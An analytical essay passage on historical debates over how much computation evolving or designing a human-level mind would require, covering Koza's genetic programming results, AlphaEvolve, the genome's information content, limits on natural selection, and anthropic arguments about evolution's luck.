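Kaplan then wrote, without mentioning a barrier, that genetic programming had begun to produce interesting results, comparable to human performance, once it used one to three brain-seconds of computing.

(The brain has at least a hundred times more connections than that. The figure looks more like a count of neurons, which Sandberg put at 10^11 to 10^12, so either Koza or Kaplan may have used the wrong word. Since 1,000 operations per second is far too high for a typical connection, the total still comes out within Carlsmith's later range.)

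Koza's published records settle part of this. Bennett and colleagues list the computing used in 23 runs that produced what they considered human-competitive results. They count processor cycles, which are only roughly equivalent to operations. On that basis, some of the runs cost:

| Result | Brain-seconds |
|---|---|
| Sorting network, the cheaper of two runs | 0.009 |
| Campbell's filter | 0.04 |
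| 96-decibel amplifier | 1.5 |
| Real-time robot controller | 6.8 |
| Voltage reference circuit | 11.4 |

The 23 runs took about 1.5 brain-seconds of computation on average, which agrees with Kaplan's notes. But 15 of them took less than one brain-second, only five took between one and three, and the largest took more than a thousand times as much computation as the smallest. So there was no threshold at which results began to appear. When Bennett and colleagues included work by other groups, they wrote of a cluster near 10^14 operations, or a tenth of a brain-second.

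The average probably also reflects how long Koza's group was willing to wait. Most of these runs used a 64-processor machine performing 0.44 × 10^15 cycles per day, and they lasted 3.5 days on average. On a later machine, about 70 times faster, a typical run lasted 3.4 days. The computation in a typical run therefore rose from about 1.5 brain-seconds to about 100, although the group had also moved on to harder problems.

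These tasks also took people more than a second of thought. Bennett and colleagues called a result human-competitive if it met any one of eight criteria, such as matching a previously patented invention. An engineer who spent one 40-hour week on a filter would have used 144,000 brain-seconds. Genetic programming appears to use very little computation by comparison, but the comparison is biased in its favor, because the engineer's brain was also seeing, remembering and controlling the body, while Koza's group had supplied the components, the simulator and the fitness measure. Still, the same figures could support optimism as easily as pessimism.

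To estimate from these results how much computation it would take to evolve a mind, Koza would have needed a rule for how the computation grows with the complexity of the thing being evolved. No attendee recorded him giving one. Suppose a mind had 1,000 components, each as hard to find as one of his circuits. If the computer could evolve them separately, the total would be about 10^18 operations, which was nearly within reach of the computers Koza's group had by 2002. If two components were useful only in combination, a blind search would have to find both at once. If each took about 30 million tests to find alone, finding the pair could take 30 million times 30 million tests, or nearly 10^15.

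Billy Brown replied on the Extropians list that researchers might evolve small components on practical machines, but that "putting it all together is a big problem". Bradbury agreed, and expected the hard part to be whatever chooses among the low-level networks' results. To show how difficult that choice is, he pointed out that people still crash cars.

### Ten times the computing for each step up

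Koza later made a stronger claim than the one about brain-seconds. He argued that his group had produced better results each time its computing power rose by about a factor of ten. In 2010 he listed the five machines it had used:

| Machine | Years | 10^15 cycles per day | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One LISP workstation | 1987–1994 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 2 |
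| 64 PowerPC processors | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 12 |
| 70 Alpha processors | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 Pentium II processors | 2000–2002 | 30 | 12 |

The number of results doesn't rise steadily, so Koza relied more on their quality. The workstation solved only toy problems. The transputers produced results that matched human work but were unrelated to patents. Later machines reproduced 20th-century inventions, then ones patented after 2000. Koza got a fifth tenfold increase by letting the fastest machine run for 28.8 days instead of the usual three or four. That run produced two new inventions that earned a US patent.

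Koza warned that cycles on different machines do different amounts of work, and that simulators used most of the computer time for most of the results. He claimed only that progress was "broadly correlated" with computing power. His group also gained experience and improved its software over those 15 years, and the table can't show how much of the progress came from hardware alone. Koza also ranked the results himself, and a patent from 2001 isn't necessarily harder to reinvent than one from 1925.

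If the pattern is real, it is more encouraging for inventors than for people trying to build a mind. Each step up took ten times as much computing, an increase that takes five years if computing power doubles every 18 months. The 28.8-day run used about 9 × 10^17 cycles. Reaching Cotra's 10^41 operations for evolution would take another 23 tenfold increases, or about 115 years at that rate. Koza's results don't imply that a mind would need that much computing, but they don't suggest a lower figure either.

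Koza was optimistic in print. *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming* counted 36 human-competitive results from the whole field. By 2010 Koza knew of 76, and he expected more, and more impressive ones, as computers got faster. The idea that his figures showed a barrier comes from Linksvayer's summary, which ended with "or something like that".

### Cheap operations and free copies

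Brown replied to Koza that AI researchers would be able to buy 10^15 operations per second for about $1 million within a decade or so. He was somewhat optimistic, since the first supercomputer to reach that speed, IBM's Roadrunner, arrived only in 2008 and cost far more.

He did not need to look so far ahead. Koza (1999) had announced his fastest machine in *1000-Pentium beowulf computer for genetic programming research* eight months before the symposium. Its 1,000 processors each ran at 350 million cycles per second, so together they could complete a brain-second in 48 minutes. The $18,000 system took about two days. A single run was therefore already cheap in 2000, but it remained unclear how many runs it would take to produce a mind.

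The other reply was Linksvayer's point about copying, which Kurzweil also made at Stanford about his own speech-recognition software. Bradbury took it further, reckoning that the materials in a brain cost only a few dollars and that the long training makes it expensive. Once people could copy the training, he said, intelligence would be "very cheap". His example was a vision chip that was supposed to sell for $6 and would do much of the work of the optic pathway, which he put at 1 to 100 billion operations per second.

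Copying spreads the cost of the search over all the copies:

cost per copy = search cost ÷ number of copies + cost of running one copy

Sharing the cost of the search among many copies doesn't help much if the search is long enough. If it took 10^41 operations and the builder sold ten billion copies, each copy's share would still be 10^31 operations, which would take a brain more than 300 million years at Koza's rate. The builder would also have to pay for the whole search before selling any copies.

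Copying components can reduce the search itself. Koza's group counted on this and designed its programs to find and reuse useful subprograms. Evolution copies too, since offspring inherit their parents' genes, so its total computation already includes much of the benefit. But a worm's improved nerve circuit couldn't pass into the ancestors of mammals, and no animal inherits what its parents learned, whereas a programmer can copy a good component from any program to any other. How much computation this saves depends on whether separately evolved components will work together, which was Brown's worry.

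### Leitl and Yudkowsky on the Extropians list

Leitl and Yudkowsky both expected AI to transform the world and thought most AI research was on the wrong track. They disagreed about whether a person could design the first version.

Leitl didn't think engineers would have to repeat evolution's search. In the summer of 1999 he proposed to let a machine with 100,000 processors rearrange computer instructions around the clock. He knew that randomly changing an instruction in an ordinary program usually crashes it, so he planned to evolve the way programs were mutated. The computer would start with a population of small programs that altered other programs, score them by how seldom they broke what they altered, and let the best ones alter one another.

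In July Yudkowsky called this "a damn big pattern-catcher". He estimated that the machine had about as much raw power as a rat's brain and about as much ability to program itself as a spider, and added that if intelligence were that simple, rats would be sentient.

The comparison with a rat depends on which estimate of the human brain one uses. If each processor did 500 million instructions per second, the whole machine would do 5 × 10^13, half of Moravec's figure for a human brain. It would be comparable to a rat's brain only under an estimate like Bostrom's 10^17. Yudkowsky's objection also misses part of the plan. Leitl wanted the machine to search for a better design, and didn't claim it would be intelligent when he switched it on. Animals not very different from rats did eventually have human descendants, but the time that took is a problem for the plan.

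Leitl gave his reasons in May 2000, in a thread about Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he admitted he hadn't read yet. It set out a design for a "seed AI", a program that people would write to understand its own code well enough to improve it. "We have no idea how to code an all-purpose metamethod", Leitl wrote, meaning a method for producing methods. He made an exception for evolving the programs themselves, because evolution had produced us and so certainly worked. He also argued that a process doesn't have to be as intelligent as its product, or people could never have evolved.

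Leitl had some experimental support. Researchers had evolved circuits on reconfigurable chips that did small tasks with far fewer parts than a human designer would use, by exploiting complex feedback that no engineer would plan. He conceded that the method didn't yet scale to complicated tasks, and he thought each new kind of hardware would need its own evolved mutations.

His argument shows that evolution can produce intelligence, but not that anyone could get enough computing power to use it. His 100,000-processor machine would perform about 1.6 × 10^21 operations in a year, 20 orders of magnitude short of Cotra's estimate. Leitl didn't cite a total for evolution, but by October 2000 he had a fuller plan, mostly for making the search smaller.

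Leitl wanted to begin with what neuroscientists know about brains, so that the computer wouldn't have to sample "the space of duds, which must be huge". He noted that an animal's brain is far from randomly wired at birth. His artificial creatures would likewise have genes that described rules for growing a network, because a short list of rules leaves far fewer things to vary than a list of every connection. The mutation program would be part of the genes and learn which of them to change and how often. Once this search had found a way to make digital systems behave intelligently, the systems could take over and improve their own software and hardware. Leitl thought people should approach that last stage "very, very carefully".

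Yudkowsky and Leitl disagreed less than they seemed to, since both wanted a system that improved itself and neither relied on purely random changes for long. Yudkowsky expected human designers to supply the understanding needed to start it, and later argued more generally that knowledge determines how much computing power AI needs. Leitl expected the computer to acquire that understanding from biology and trial and error, on as much hardware as possible. He ended his October message by joking that he would ignore Yudkowsky until Yudkowsky had powerful enough hardware.

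Neither plan got a real test. Leitl had no such machine, and Yudkowsky never built a seed AI.

### De Garis's artificial brain

Hugo de Garis had a computer built for evolving circuits, and Leitl thought he was smart to try this. De Garis led a "brain builder" group at ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, and later worked at Starlab in Belgium. In 1997 his group hired an American firm, Genobyte, to design the computer, which was meant for evolving brains. According to Times Higher Education's *Cutting edge*, it could evolve a circuit module of more than 1,000 artificial neurons in about a second. It then copied the best version into a large memory and started on the next module.

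The group wanted to join tens of thousands of these modules into a brain that would control a life-sized robot kitten. An early plan had called for a billion neurons, and a later one for up to 40 million. In *An artificial brain*, De Garis and Korkin (2001) announced a target of 75 million.

Evolution produced only the inside of each module. A person had to decide what each module should do and write a test for it, and another had to design the brain that connected them. A brain of 75 million neurons would need about 75,000 modules. The machine could evolve them all in 21 hours at one second each, but a person who took an hour to specify each one and worked 2,000 hours a year would need more than 37 years.

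Leitl thought the project had poor prospects for other reasons. He thought de Garis was working alone, might be missing some essential component, and had lost the AI community's respect by writing about godlike machines called "artilects". Above all, he considered the hardware puny and would have bought tens of thousands of cheap signal-processing chips instead. Faster hardware would have shortened the 21 hours but not the 37 years.

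Starlab went bankrupt in 2001, and de Garis never completed the kitten's brain. Because the project ran out of money first, its failure is weak evidence about whether evolved modules could have worked together. The project's design is better evidence for Holland's view, because the project still needed people to know what the parts of a brain do.

### Searches with informed guesses

Turing suggested that an experimenter could choose better mutations than chance would. This was hard to automate in 2000, when no program could suggest sensible changes to code, but large language models now can. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that follows the steps of genetic programming but uses language models to generate the variations. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic test. The model reads some of the best programs so far, along with their scores, and proposes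 an edit. The system runs the edited program, scores it and keeps it if it is good enough to build on.

DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three quarters of them and beat it on about a fifth. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous general-purpose method, which dated from 1969. The results got worse when the researchers removed the evolutionary part or used only a smaller language model, so both selection and the quality of the guesses mattered.

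Informed guesses greatly reduce the number of attempts a search needs. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve could work with thousands of proposals, while FunSearch, its 2023 predecessor, had used millions from a weaker model. Koza's 23 runs averaged 33 million tests. Comparing AlphaEvolve with Koza's runs suggests a reduction of between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold, though the comparison is loose because the problems were different. The reduction may be even larger, since a blind search might never have solved AlphaEvolve's problems.

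The saving in operations is another matter, because each guess is expensive. Google hasn't published the size of its models, but suppose one uses 10^11 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and reads or writes 10,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per proposal. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a proposal costs:

2 × 10^11 operations × 10,000 tokens = 2 × 10^15 operations

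That is two of Koza's brain-seconds for a single mutation. Five thousand proposals would take 10^19 operations, about ten times as many as Koza's 28.8-day run, not counting the computation for the tests or the much larger amount for training the model. AlphaEvolve therefore replaced a huge number of blind attempts with a few thousand informed ones that each took far more computation. It could do so because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human-written code and mathematics.

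This favours Turing and Yudkowsky over a literal reading of the evolution-scale view, since a searcher with relevant knowledge can skip most of what a blind one would try. It also partly vindicates Leitl, who had wanted a machine to learn which mutations are worth making. But nobody can apply the same reduction directly to evolution's 10^41 operations. AlphaEvolve works only where a computer can score the answer automatically, such as a matrix method or the speed of a program. DeepMind used it to speed up part of the software that trains its Gemini models, scoring each version by its running time, and this cut the models' training time by about 1 per cent.

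## How much of the mind's design is in the genome

Evolution's search took an enormous amount of computation, but each animal inherits the result in its genome, its complete set of DNA. The genome's size limits how much design the search can have produced, and so how much an AI builder would have to find, copy or write. This limit is low, and people in the debate drew opposite conclusions from it.

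### Too short to list the connections

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, so it takes 2 bits to record which one sits at each position. The human genome has about 3.1 billion positions, or base pairs:

3.1 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10^9 bits, or 775 megabytes

At the one byte per synapse that Moravec and Bostrom both allowed, an adult brain holds about 10^14 bytes, roughly 130,000 times as much as the genome. Listing just the target of each of the 10^14 synapses would take even more, 3.7 × 10^15 bits or some 600,000 times the size of the genome, because picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits. In his reply to Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil put the ratio at a million, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) gives at least six orders of magnitude.

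The argument that a genome is too small to store a brain's wiring works only for large brains. A yes-or-no table of every possible connection among the roundworm's 302 neurons would take 302 × 302 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, which would easily fit in a genome. The same table for a human brain would take about 10^22 bits, far more than the human genome can hold. Human genes must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a wiring diagram.

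### A design of tens of megabytes

Kurzweil thought only a small part of the genome was useful information. He reduced it from 800 million bytes to 23 million by removing redundancy, such as a sequence called ALU that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. But according to Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?*, the best ordinary compression programs save only about 25 per cent, which leaves some 580 megabytes. They can save more than 99 per cent by recording only how one person's genome differs from a reference genome, but then unpacking the file requires the reference too.

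So a figure like Kurzweil's depends on judging that most DNA does nothing important. This judgment has decent support. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) cites evidence that less than 15 per cent of the human genome is under detectable selection, which is at most 116 megabytes. The paper adds that the rest could still hold considerable information, spread thinly over many positions. Baum's estimate of 80 million bits is only 10 megabytes. All these figures cover the whole body as well as the brain, and they leave out the machinery in the egg cell that reads the DNA.

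*Project to Build Programs that Understand* (Baum 2008), an abstract for a 2009 conference on AGI, uses the growth of a limb to explain how so little information can be enough. A software engineer might specify every bone, muscle, nerve and blood vessel separately. That would take a huge program, and any change to a bone would need matching changes everywhere else. In an embryo, the bones grow out, muscle cells attach themselves to the bones, nerves grow towards the muscles, and blood vessels towards cells that are short of oxygen. If a mutation changes the bones, the other tissues adjust without new instructions.

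Kurzweil similarly wrote that much of the brain's early wiring is random, and that its connections then organise themselves as the person encounters the world.

### Baum's conclusion and Kurzweil's

Baum thought the mind works because its program is short. A program with enough room can memorise the answer to every problem it has been given, but it will then be useless on a new one. A short program that solves a vast number of problems has no room to memorise the answers, so it must have captured something about how the world is organised. Baum called this Occam's razor, after the old rule of preferring simple explanations.

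A simple count shows why this is plausible. There are 2^n programs that are n bits long. Suppose that a program which has captured nothing about the world passes each of m yes-or-no tests with a probability of one half. The expected number of programs that pass every test by luck is:

2^n × 2^−m = 2^(n − m)

If the program is 80 million bits long and has passed 100 more tests than that, the expected number of programs of that length that would pass them all by luck is 2^−100, or less than one in 10^30, so luck is a very poor explanation. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that future problems will resemble past ones. Evolution also has no fixed set of tests. Palermo, reviewing Baum's book, doubted that anyone could even say whether humans or ants are fitter.

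Baum's next step made him pessimistic. Finding short programs that fit the data is NP-hard in any interesting case, he argued, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast on large examples. He thought it "hopeless" to simulate evolution, even though researchers had or would soon have as much computing power as a brain, because evolution had gone through some 10^44 creatures. (His book had said 10^35. The larger number makes sense only if it includes microbes. With 5 × 10^30 of them alive at a time for 3.5 billion years, a new generation every hour gives about 1.5 × 10^44.)

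He thought writing the program by hand was hopeless too. The mind seems to contain many ingenious modules, and he judged that working out each one would take at least a doctoral dissertation. People can't work them out by introspection either, because they know when they are using a concept but not how the brain computes it, much as someone can use Microsoft Word without knowing its code.

As a compromise, he proposed a design tool called Artificial Genie. A person would name a concept and supply examples, and the computer would search for a small program that computed it. That program would then become a building block for the next search. Dividing the problem this way can greatly shorten the search, provided the person chooses pieces that the computer can test separately. Trying every 60-bit program takes about 10^18 attempts, while trying every version of six separate 10-bit pieces takes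 about 6,000.

Kurzweil drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same numbers. He pointed out that 23 million bytes was smaller than Microsoft Word, and wrote that the brain's initial design comes from "a program that is not extreme in its complexity". That made his plan to copy the brain's methods region by region look feasible.

A software company could write a program of this size, since 23 megabytes is about 575,000 lines of code at 40 bytes per line, but a small file can still be hard to understand. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also brought up Microsoft Word, in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), writing that almost all of the program file would look like garbage to him if he printed it out. He was arguing about whether unexplained DNA is really junk, but his example is also a good reply to Kurzweil. Companies can write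 Word because they start with readable source code and know what each part is for. Baum suspected that evolution's short programs might be inherently hard to understand.

### Short answers and long searches

A short answer can take a huge amount of computation to find. A cryptographic key, for example, is commonly 128 bits, or 16 bytes, long. Someone who can only try keys and see whether they work must try, on average, half of the 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible keys. That is more attempts than the 10^38 instructions Drexler allowed for simulating every brain from the Cambrian until humanity. Kurzweil's 23 megabytes is 1.4 million times longer than the key, so the genome's small size can't show that a mind would take little computation to find.

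It doesn't show that finding one would take a lot of computation, either. Guessing a key is hard because a key with 127 correct bits fails as completely as one with none. Evolution could build on partial success, since a slightly better eye could mean slightly more descendants. Baum knew this, and explained in his book that small changes let a search judge each part in the context of the whole. NP-hardness also concerns the worst cases. Evolution only needed a program good enough to survive, not the shortest possible one, and Palermo thought a procedure of small improvements might find one with fairly little computation.

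Evolving through small improvements isn't always quick. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019) considers how fitness varies across possible genomes when the effect of one gene depends on others. In some cases, evolution would need an infeasible number of steps to reach even a local peak, a genome that no single change can improve. Nobody knows whether this is true of the genes that build brains. Evolution had enough resources to find the genomes it did, but those resources were far greater than any engineer's.

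Kurzweil could also reply that engineers have the lock and can take it apart. This is his best answer to the key example, and it greatly weakens Baum's point about blind search. But scientists have had a nearly complete human genome sequence since 2003, and they still can't read the brain's design from it. The genome is a program for a cell, so running it as written would mean simulating the chemistry of a growing embryo. Kurzweil wanted to translate it into a program for a computer, and the translation might be much longer than the original.

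### How much selection can add in a generation

A genome of tens of megabytes also raises the question of how fast natural selection could have put the information there. Yudkowsky tried to answer it on 4 November 2007. Suppose two parents have 16 children, of whom only two survive to reproduce. Selection has then picked one child in eight:

log2(16 ÷ 2) = 3 bits

Yudkowsky thought the figure for mammals was closer to 1 bit, which corresponds to two of every four children surviving. The limit applies to the species' whole gene pool in each generation, not to each animal, because the same deaths have to select for every useful mutation. He took this part of the argument from a 1995 paper by R. P. Worden, who had calculated that the limit is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction.

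Yudkowsky then added his own limit on the total. Copying DNA introduces about one error per 10^8 bases per generation, and most errors that matter are harmful. By a rule known as "one mutation, one death", removing each harmful error eventually takes one death. If mammals can sustain only about one such death per surviving animal, selection can protect about 10^8 bases, or 25 megabytes, from decay, which is very close to Kurzweil's figure.

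The second calculation was wrong. Yudkowsky wrote a small simulation to check it, got different results, and added a note advising readers not to cite it. LessWrong Wiki explains that even if each mutation has to be removed by a death, one death can remove many mutations, because the animals that die tend to carry the most. If animals carry N harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the number varies between them by about √N, so removing the half with the most mutations lowers the average by about √N. Under these assumptions, the amount of DNA that selection can protect grows with the inverse square of the error rate. At an error rate of 10^-8, selection can protect very roughly 10^16 bases, millions of times more than the human genome contains. The useful part of the genome may still be about 25 megabytes, but the second calculation doesn't establish that.

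The physicist David MacKay had already challenged the limit on speed in 1999. He found that a population evolving by mutation alone gains up to about 1 bit per generation, while a sexually reproducing one can gain on the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of 6.2 × 10^9 bits, that is nearly 80,000 bits per generation. Sex speeds up evolution because a descendant can inherit useful mutations that arose in different animals, which would otherwise have to compete. MacKay assumed that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the others. Worden later objected that no real organism is like that, and maintained that his own limit was correct.

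Hledík and colleagues went a long way towards reconciling these results. They measured information by how far selection shifts the outcome of evolution away from what chance would have produced, and proved a general limit:

bits gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, C is a measure of how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. This limit is about N times higher than the early ones. The early limits are right for strong selection, which requires many deaths to spread one mutation quickly. Weak selection on many genes at once gains far more information from the same variation in fitness. In one of their examples, the population is 10,000, C is 0.03, and the limit is 600 bits per generation. They doubted that real populations had sustained such a rate, since some selection is strong and changing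 conditions can reverse earlier gains.

Even at Yudkowsky's 1 bit per generation, evolution had enough time to produce the whole design. If generations lasted a year on average, 600 million years would allow 6 × 10^8 bits, or 75 megabytes. The disagreement matters more for the part that is uniquely human. There have been about 250,000 generations of 20 years each in the five million years since the split from chimpanzees. In that time, selection could have added only 31 kilobytes for the body and brain together at 1 bit per generation, but 19 megabytes at 600 bits, which is nearly as much as Kurzweil's estimate for the entire design.

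By the same estimates, evolution produced little information for the computation it used. Dividing Cotra's 10^41 operations by Baum's 80 million bits gives about 10^33 operations per bit. An animal's brain may work for years, but selection depends only on how many descendants the animal leaves. Turing's experimenter, who can see why a machine failed, would learn far more from each test.

### Hardwiring and plasticity

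Bostrom planned to let an artificial brain learn as a child does. In 1998 he wrote that, even with a short genome, this would be unexpectedly difficult if the human brain relied on "a colossal amount of genetic hardwiring", with a separate and complicated inborn structure for every mental ability. Researchers would then have to discover and copy each structure.

Bostrom concluded from the evidence that the cortex starts out as a fairly general-purpose mechanism and that most of its specialised circuits come from experience. Children can often recover from large injuries to the cortex because other areas take over the lost functions. In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and that area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex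 to read Braille by touch. The cortex also looks very similar across regions and across species.

One exception is the hippocampus, an older structure that is essential for forming memories. People who lose it can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over. Whales and dolphins pose a different problem because they have bigger cortices than people but, as far as Bostrom knew, no abstract language. He suggested that a simple genetic difference, such as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, might explain this.

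Others on the Extropians list held a similar view. In October 2000, J. R. Molloy quoted the robotics researcher Stefan Schaal, who thought the genome must supply the right learning algorithms and biases, and that the brain could then organise itself.

Baum put much more weight on what is inborn. He argued in his book that most of the learning behind a human mind took place during evolution, and that a child learning to talk mostly attaches labels to concepts that the genes already predispose the brain to form. He pointed out that adults can train as doctors at 40 but can't pick up a language as effortlessly as a child, and that children whose parents speak a pidgin, a makeshift mixture of languages, turn it into a complete new language. Language models have since become fluent without built-in language modules, which counts against the idea that such modules are necessary, though the models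 learned from far more words than any child hears.

The evidence about plasticity is weaker than Bostrom made it sound. It shows that regions of the cortex can take over one another's functions, so they probably share a design, but that design need not be simple. The ferret experiment would have had the same result if every region used the same five megabytes of intricate inborn machinery. The size of the genome is better evidence against a huge amount of hardwiring, because it applies however the brain works. But a few megabytes of unfamiliar design could still take researchers decades to understand.

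Bostrom also argued that the human brain evolved from those of our ape-like ancestors too quickly for selection to have added much specific content. If selection adds 1 bit per generation, he was clearly right, because it could have added only 31 kilobytes in that time. Under the limit Hledík and colleagues proved, his argument is only suggestive.

### The genomic bottleneck

Neuroscientists now call the mismatch between genome and brain the genomic bottleneck. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes how Anthony Zador extended the idea into a criticism of AI methods that rely purely on learning from data, since animals are born with strong biases about what and how to learn. Zador also suspected that the bottleneck is useful because it forces brains to be adaptable. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works, quotes him asking whether the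 genome's limited capacity might be "a feature, not a bug". This is close to Baum's argument from Occam's razor, but Zador and his colleague Alexei Koulakov turned it into a testable algorithm.

*Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes several methods of this kind. One gives every artificial neuron a barcode and trains a small "genomic" network to work out the strength of a connection from the barcodes of the two neurons it joins. Another gives each neuron a profile of g genes and stores a g × g table of how the genes interact. For n neurons, the quantities to store are:

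full list of connections: n × n

profiles and gene table: 2 × n × g + g × g

With 1,000 neurons and 10 genes, the description needs 20,100 numbers instead of a million. In a third approach, researchers evolved only the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another, and the resulting networks could control movement before any learning. This is good evidence that a short set of wiring rules can produce at least simple innate abilities.

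*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether compressing a network's design also improves the network. A small network generated the connections of a larger one, and the researchers compared this with training the larger network directly. The compressed networks solved tasks of equal complexity more efficiently, and their advantage held as the tasks and networks grew. This supports Baum and Zador's view that a tight limit on the design favours reusable solutions. But the researchers used only two kinds of task: determining whether a count is odd or even, and remembering an item to compare it with a later one.

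The barcode method also differs from evolution in the order of its steps. Researchers first train the large network by ordinary backpropagation, then train the small one to reproduce it. This avoids a blind search among short programs, which Baum thought hopeless, but it still requires the computation needed to train the large network.

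## Whether evolution's success shows that intelligence is easy to find

Evolution produced the human brain by blind search, a method Baum thought hopeless for finding a mind. Optimists argued that if a process with no foresight could find human intelligence, engineers who can plan ahead should find it with much less work.

Moravec made this argument in March 1998, in a reply to Hanson. He assumed that engineers could produce AI with a feasible amount of trial and error because evolution had needed only a limited number of "survival experiments". He put that number at no more than about 10^18, "including all the failures", and added that engineering had already covered much of the same ground.

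Moravec didn't explain the 10^18. It can't include every animal that ever lived, since Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insects alive today at 10^19. It would fit a count of our own ancestors and their contemporaries of the same species. A billion animals at a time, with a new generation every year for 600 million years, comes to 6 × 10^17. Baum counted 10^35 creatures, which makes the number of experiments sound much less limited.

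The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, set out a more cautious version:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers used "AI" to mean a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. A disaster could prevent AI, or people could decide not to build it. He supported the second premise by arguing that evolution works without any intelligence, so people should be able to do the same job much faster by using theirs.

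Chalmers accepted that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed "an enormous amount of luck". He suggested adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes the second premise easier to defend, but anyone who thinks evolution was extraordinarily lucky will reject the first. The argument therefore needs evidence about how lucky evolution was.

### Why success on Earth is weak evidence

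Suppose a trillion planets have life. If intelligent beings evolve on half of them, there will be 500 billion civilisations. If they evolve on only one planet in a billion, there will be 1,000. Evolution almost always fails to produce intelligence in the second case, but in both cases every civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, because the planets where it failed have no one to observe the failure.

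The argument that evolution's success shows intelligence is easy to find is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Moravec's 10^18 experiments included the failures on Earth but not those on other planets.

Shulman and Bostrom considered an extreme case in which human-level intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. At such odds, the objection works only if the universe is big enough. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars. If nothing existed beyond it, there would almost certainly be no civilisations, so our existence would be excellent evidence against those odds. In an infinite universe, however, human-level intelligence would still evolve somewhere.

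Luck also affects the estimates of search cost. Someone who simulated evolution on one planet after another until it worked would expect to pay:

expected search cost = cost of simulating one planet ÷ chance of success on each

If evolution had only a one-in-a-billion chance of producing intelligence, repeating Cotra's 10^41 operations until it succeeded would take about 10^50 operations on average. Evolution's computation on Earth is therefore a safe upper limit only if Earth wasn't unusually lucky.

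Shulman and Bostrom also considered a version of the argument that doesn't involve simulating evolution. If evolution found intelligence without extraordinary luck, then workable designs can't be very rare, and engineers will probably find one by some method. This version avoids the enormous amount of computation a simulation would need, but it still assumes that evolution wasn't very lucky. It also assumes that a problem evolution can solve won't be extremely difficult for engineers. Shulman and Bostrom noted that a person with enough confidence in engineers wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

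### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom compared two rules for reasoning about this question. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were randomly selected from some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

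They illustrated the difference with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Each person knows this and has to work out how the coin fell:

| Rule | Before learning the room number | After learning that it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails are equally likely | Heads is 100 times as likely |
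| SIA | Tails is 100 times as likely | Heads and tails are equally likely |

Under SSA, a low room number favours heads because everyone has one if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent do if it landed tails. Under SIA, a person starts out favouring tails by 100 to 1 because tails creates 100 times as many people, and learning that their room number is low brings the odds back to even.

If the group is all evolved intelligent beings, SSA implies that our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, since everyone in the group comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. SIA implies that easy evolution is about 10^1000 times as likely as the extreme case, because easy evolution produces that many more civilisations. Someone who accepted SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the extreme case was false, even if all the other evidence favoured it by a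 trillion trillion to one.

SIA therefore restores the optimistic argument with almost no biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that many people would object to reaching such a strong conclusion this way. SIA also requires anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like us to become certain that they exist. However, it doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, few civilisations would arise, as ours did, on a planet 4.5 billion years old.

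A rule that could outweigh almost any fossil evidence is an unreliable basis for forecasting AI. The details of Earth's history matter much more under the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Any ability that human intelligence requires must have evolved at least once among our ancestors, however unlikely that was. It didn't have to evolve separately in other animals, so the selection effect can't explain the cases where it did. Biologists call such cases convergent evolution.

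Shulman and Bostrom gave the example of echolocation, which people don't need in order to exist. If we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

Several animals only distantly related to us are impressively intelligent. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Our line separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated from our line about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and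 can recognise themselves in mirrors.

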